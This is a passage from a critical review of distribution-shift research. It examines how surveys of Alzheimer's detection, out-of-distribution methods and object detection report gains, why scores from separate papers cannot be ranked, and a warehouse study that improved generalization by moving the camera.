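Loza and colleagues also conclude that models trained on real tables score higher than models trained on synthetic ones but are no more robust. That comparison is unreliable because they group TabFM with the models trained on real tables but describe it as trained on synthetic ones. Their observations on computing requirements are more useful. One model needed a reduced training set for a task with fewer than 12,000 records, even on a graphics card with 47 gigabytes of memory.

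Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, show that robust training can help a tabular foundation model more than it did in WhyShift. TabPFN predicts a new case by a weighted vote of the labelled training cases, and cases from a rare group may get most of their votes from the common groups. They retrain only the part of the network that sets the weights, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total. They sort the training cases into groups automatically and minimise the error on the worst group, without any labels from the target. In a simulation, a rare group's own training cases typically supplied 23% of the vote on a new case from that group before retraining and 56% after.

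The income task tested three shifts between states: Arizona to Massachusetts, Massachusetts to Michigan, and Michigan to Arizona. Each test divided people into four groups by income and one other attribute. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups was 78.2% for both TabPFN and XGBoost. The better of two versions of the robust adaptation raised this average to 79.2% and accuracy on the worst group from 64.2% to 71.9%. In Michigan, however, both versions lowered the average and the worst group's accuracy.

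Kim and colleagues' results also allow a rough crossed comparison. GEORGE, an older method, also sorts cases into groups and minimises the worst group's error, but it trains a network from scratch. The table gives the worst group's accuracy, averaged over the three moves, and uses the version of Kim and colleagues' method most like GEORGE.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 62.6% | 62.9% |
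| TabPFN | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Robust training gained 0.2 points on the network trained from scratch and 4.0 on TabPFN. Robust training and the switch to TabPFN reinforce each other, unlike the two remedies in the invented example, which overlap, and 3.8 of the 5.7 points appear only when both changes are present. Someone who had tested robust training only on the network trained from scratch would have dismissed it. The cells differ in other ways, such as how many parameters the training changes, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

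The size of the gain also depends on the choice of measure. The four groups count equally regardless of size, so a model can improve on the worst group while making more mistakes in a larger one. A team that wants to lower its total target error would also need the ordinary error rate, and results for models that had also trained on a few dozen labelled records from the new state.

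## What applied surveys report and what they leave out

A team that works with brain scans or warehouse cameras is unlikely to find a crossed experiment on its own problem, so it will probably start with a survey of methods. It will hope to learn how much of its target excess error each remedy would remove. Three recent surveys do little to answer that question, for different reasons.

*Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 studies that use brain scans, electrical recordings, eye movements or speech. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) covers machine learning in general. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that find and label objects in pictures,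 and the use of simulated or generated pictures to train them.

| | Huang and colleagues | Tamang and colleagues | Hofmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common baseline | No, each study has its own | No, best score from each paper | No scores |
| Source and target error | Both for a few studies | Scores on the target dataset | No figures |
| Reference model trained on the target | None in the tables | None | None |
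| Kind of shift | Source and target listed for each study | Covariate or "semantic" | Described in prose |
| Comparison with new data | No, but use of target labels is listed | None | In words only |
| Costs | In words only | In words only | In words only |

### What the three surveys contain

Huang and colleagues come closest to what a team needs. For each study they list the source, the target, whether the method trained on target labels, and how the researchers split the data, and they write "NR" where a study does not report any of these. They also mark 20 of the 83 studies as addressing other tasks, mostly estimating where a person is looking.

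The survey's table gives scores on both source and target data for only one of the 31 brain-scan studies. That study's model was right for 88% of people in the North American data it was trained on and 84% of people in a Japanese dataset. Eleven entries have no figure, only a remark such as a statement that the method beat earlier ones.

The clearest pair of scores is for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from gaze and head movements. Its accuracy was 91.1% on people like those in its training data and 83.3% on people from nursing homes and senior centres. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the 7.8-point drop occurred because the second group is harder to diagnose. That group had only 44 people. If each counts as one test case, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy on them is about 70% to 91.5%, so the drop could be due to chance.

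Tamang and colleagues chart the highest score each paper reports for its method, and they state that they did not rerun any experiments. One of their charts for covariate shift shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. The training and test images in that dataset come from the same distribution, so the chart measures how well pretrained networks learn a new task from labeled examples and does not show how much distribution shift raises error.

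Another of their tables rates the "generalization capability" of whole families of methods. Transfer learning, which uses labelled target data, gets "poor", domain adaptation gets "moderate", and domain generalisation gets "strong". These ratings may fairly describe what each family aims for, since only domain generalisation tries to cover unseen targets. For a team with one known target, the order should be reversed, because labelled data from that target are the most direct way to learn its rule.

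They also cover conditional shift more narrowly than they define it. They define semantic shift as a change in the relation of Y to X, but most of the methods they list under it deal with new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Recognising that the fox is neither can prevent a mistake, but it doesn't help a team whose model has learned another state's rules for food stamps.

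Hofmeijer and colleagues give no scores, but they describe what new data can add. In several studies, a small number of real pictures greatly improved a detector trained on synthetic ones, possibly by correcting shortcuts based on flaws in the synthetic pictures. Detectors trained on real pictures seem to differ from those trained on synthetic ones mainly in their later layers, which combine simple visual cues, and changing those layers may take few examples. Hofmeijer and colleagues also report that varied synthetic pictures often help more than realistic ones. A team can't use the survey to decide how many real pictures to collect, because it doesn't report how many the studies used or how much error they removed.

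Sorting methods by mechanism also puts design and data in the same category. Under "diversification", Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss mirrored photographs and hand-built simulations, which count as design, together with images from large generative models, which count as data. Huang and colleagues list a model pretrained on eleven collections of brain recordings alongside methods that only change the training objective. Much of that model's gain of about nine points in F1 score may come from the extra recordings.

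### Why scores from separate papers cannot be ranked

Two papers can use the same test images but differ in the pretrained network, the number of settings tried, and whether target labels were used to choose among those settings. Each of these differences can affect the results more than the method does.

Suppose a survey lists two methods for the same target, method A with 82% accuracy and method B with 88%. Both papers also trained an ordinary model with ERM. They used the same architecture, but method B's paper used weights pretrained on far more images.

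| | ERM | New method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on method A, older weights | 79% | 82% | 3 |
| Paper on method B, newer weights | 87% | 88% | 1 |

A reader who compares method B with the ERM score from the older paper will credit the method with a nine-point gain. Eight of those points come from the newer weights, so a team that used method B with the older weights should not expect them.

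Method A isn't necessarily better either. Its three-point gain might disappear with the newer weights, as most of one method's gain in new kitchens did when Dong and colleagues changed the encoders. Someone would have to train method A with the newer weights to find out. A team that used both methods might also gain less than four points, because the methods may correct some of the same mistakes, as the overlapping remedies did in the crossed experiment.

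Pretraining can also change whether an architecture appears to handle shift well. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a transformer-based detector, ViTDet, that does well under shift after pretraining on massive datasets but much worse after training on smaller ones. A table that reported only one of these results would be misleading.

Taking the highest reported score also adds a bias. Suppose a paper tests ten versions of a method that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of the ten will score about 86.5% on average. A paper that tests one version will usually report a lower score, even if its method is just as good.

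Ranking the studies in the Alzheimer's survey by accuracy would favor those with the weakest tests. The highest accuracy among the brain-scan studies, 99.8%, comes from a study that never tested its model on a separate collection of scans. Huang and colleagues flag a risk of leakage in that study. Leakage can happen when slices of one person's scan end up in both the training and test sets. They mark ten of the 31 studies as tested within a single collection. A model that scores 84% on data from another country may well be more useful than one that scores 99.8% on data from the same collection it was trained on.

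Even a gain over a study's own baseline may not show improvement across domains. Huang and colleagues cite a rise from 82.6% to about 88% in detecting the disease from speech as an example of such improvement. Both scores came from the same set of recordings, the first using transcripts typed by people and the second using automatic ones. Their own table lists this as a test within one collection, so the rise isn't evidence that the method closes a gap between two collections.

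### What the surveys' authors could reply

Most surveys aim to describe the available methods, which doesn't require ranking them. For example, *applications of domain generalization to machine fault diagnosis*, a 2025 survey, groups methods by their basic principles and design motivations, which helps an engineer who wants to know what exists. Huang and colleagues decline to rank methods, and warn that the popularity of adversarial training reflects research interest rather than proven effectiveness. The argument that a survey doesn't need to rank methods is weaker when it includes a chart of best scores, because such a chart has little use except for ranking.

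Surveys also can't report what the original studies left out. *Advances in automated fetal brain MRI segmentation and biometry*, an account of a 2024 competition, notes that the sources of shift in medical imaging are "rarely disentangled". Huang and colleagues considered adding columns for sample size and statistical uncertainty, but too few studies reported them consistently. Even a column full of "NR" (not reported) would be useful, because it would show a team how little they can rely on the scores next to it.

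Finally, target data are sometimes unavailable. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* that nobody can collect tissue images covering every variation, because labelling takes time and skilled annotators, and patient privacy restricts access. Hofmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about military images.

This is a good reason to develop methods that need no target data, but it doesn't fully explain why reference models are missing. Any study that reports accuracy on a target had labelled target cases to test on, and researchers with several thousand could have set some aside to train a reference model. The 44 people in the eye-tracking study were too few for this.

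### What a survey can still do

A survey can regroup its existing results by the shift and by the information each method used. In their tables, Huang and colleagues report seven gains in target accuracy, of roughly 5 to 22 points, from several brain-scan studies. In the table below, ADNI, AIBL, OASIS and MIRIAD are public collections of scans, and Tongji is a private one.

| Source and target | Target labels in training | Gain in target accuracy (points) |
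|---|---|---|
| Between ADNI, AIBL and OASIS | No | 8 |
| Several collections, including AIBL and MIRIAD | No | 9 |
| OASIS to ADNI | No | 10.9 |
| Between diagnostic tasks within ADNI | Yes | 5–10 |
| ADNI to AIBL | Yes | Up to 10 |
| ADNI to Tongji | Yes, a few | 20 |
| ADNI to Tongji | Unclear | 22 |

The single range of 5 to 22 points doesn't show that the gains without target labels are all between 8 and 11 points, or that both gains of 20 or more were on the Tongji scans. Target labels may have produced those large gains, or the original models may have done so badly on the Tongji scans that any remedy would have helped a lot. The study with the largest gain can't show which explanation is right, because one of the survey's tables marks its method as unsupervised and another lists it as using target labels. The survey lacks a comparison of the same model on the Tongji scans, adapted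 once with target labels and once without.

Dong and colleagues name the kind of shift in each of their tasks, such as a change of environment for new kitchens, a change of appearance for cartoons, and a change of operating conditions for motors at new speeds. Special methods closed much more of the gap in the kitchens than in the cartoons. With only one dataset for each kind of shift, we can't tell whether the kind explains the difference, but a survey with ten datasets for each might show whether it does.

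Jahanifar and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift in pathology, each of which needs a different remedy. A new scanner changes the colours of a slide, a new set of patients changes how common each diagnosis is, two pathologists may label the same cell differently, and cancer cells may look different in late-stage patients. They also ran their own benchmark of 28 algorithms on one problem instead of relying on published scores. Careful experiment design and stain augmentation, which varies the colours of the dyes in the training pictures, can be very effective. Stain augmentation may help with a new scanner, but it can't correct inconsistent labels, and the benchmark found no method that suits every case.

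A survey or competition that has results for individual cases can estimate which differences are associated with the largest drops in performance. In the fetal brain competition, programs outlined structures in MRI scans, and the organisers scored them by the Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average score differed by about 0.10 between the worst and best image quality, 0.075 between the worst and best hospital, 0.05 across stages of pregnancy, and only 0.008 between healthy and abnormal brains. These figures can't be added up, since scores may be low at a hospital because its images are poor, and the organisers do not present them as causal. Even so, they give a team good reason to check image quality before paying for more scans of abnormal brains.

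A survey can also separate strong tests from weak ones. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*, a systematic review of work from 2018 to 2025, groups studies by evaluation method, so it does not mix scores from a new hospital with scores on more slides from the training hospital.

### A study that moved the camera

Some remedies for distribution shift don't appear in a catalogue of algorithms. *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Amazon on lifts that carry goods between floors. The goods rest on forks, and misplaced prongs can cause a crash. Normally, each new warehouse needs its own pictures, labels and retraining. The researchers instead trained their models only on laboratory pictures, then tried to make the warehouse pictures look like them.

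They first compared camera positions. Some views showed several forks and a lot of background, whereas a view from the front showed one fork against the wall of the lift, which looks much the same everywhere. They also set the camera to take a picture when something moved through a marked area, so each fork appeared in roughly the same place.

Unlike both remedies compared so far, this approach leaves the training data and the model unchanged and moves the target distribution Q closer to the source distribution P. Tamang and colleagues divide the remedies for covariate shift into transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, and this approach fits none of the three categories.

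The researchers trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory pictures and tested them on 1,089 pictures from one warehouse. The laboratory score is mean average precision for finding the parts of a fork, while the warehouse score is the share of pictures for which the system correctly judged whether the fork was faulty.

| Detector | Laboratory score | Warehouse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% |
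| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The choice of model therefore made a large difference even with the same camera and trigger, and the laboratory scores barely predicted it. The researchers attribute Grounding DINO's lead to its transformer architecture. But the model also normally starts from weights pretrained on a large set of images and text, so its lead may come partly from data, as in the example of methods A and B.

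The researchers tested the three detectors on warehouse pictures only from the better camera position, so the experiment can't show how much that position helped. A crossed experiment would have tested each detector at both positions, giving six results instead of the three they report.

The accuracy figures also don't measure missed faults. For every detector, accuracy and the false alarm rate add up to exactly 100%, as they do when none of the test pictures shows a faulty fork. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored 100%. The 1,089 pictures also all came from 20 forks in a single lift, so they amount to far fewer than 1,089 independent tests.

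The researchers propose reporting a fork only after two alarms, which they calculate would in theory reduce the false alarm rate to zero. But by their own figures, each fork appeared in about 54 pictures and set off about four alarms, so most healthy forks would still be reported. If each picture independently had a 6.6% chance of a false alarm, about 88% of healthy forks would have at least two in 54 pictures. The rule could work only if it required the two alarms to come close together.

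At a second warehouse, the approach failed before any model could be tested. Wires blocked the intended camera position, and a fisheye camera mounted on the wires could not see parts of the fork. The researchers estimated that covering the varied backgrounds there would take more than 100,000 training pictures, about 17 times as many as they had. The estimate suggests how many pictures a good camera position might save, so a team that can choose where to put its sensors should try better positions before paying for so many labels.

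### Questions to ask of a survey

- Did the methods under comparison start from the same pretrained weights, and did the researchers tune them equally?
- What did ordinary training score under the same conditions, and did the same researchers run it?
- What was each model's error on the source as well as on the target?
- How well did a model trained on labelled target data do?
- What changed between source and target, and did the relation of Y to X change with it?
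- Which methods used target data, including for choosing settings?
- How many separate people, machines or sites does each score rest on?
- Did anyone try spending the same money on new data, or on a better way of collecting the inputs?
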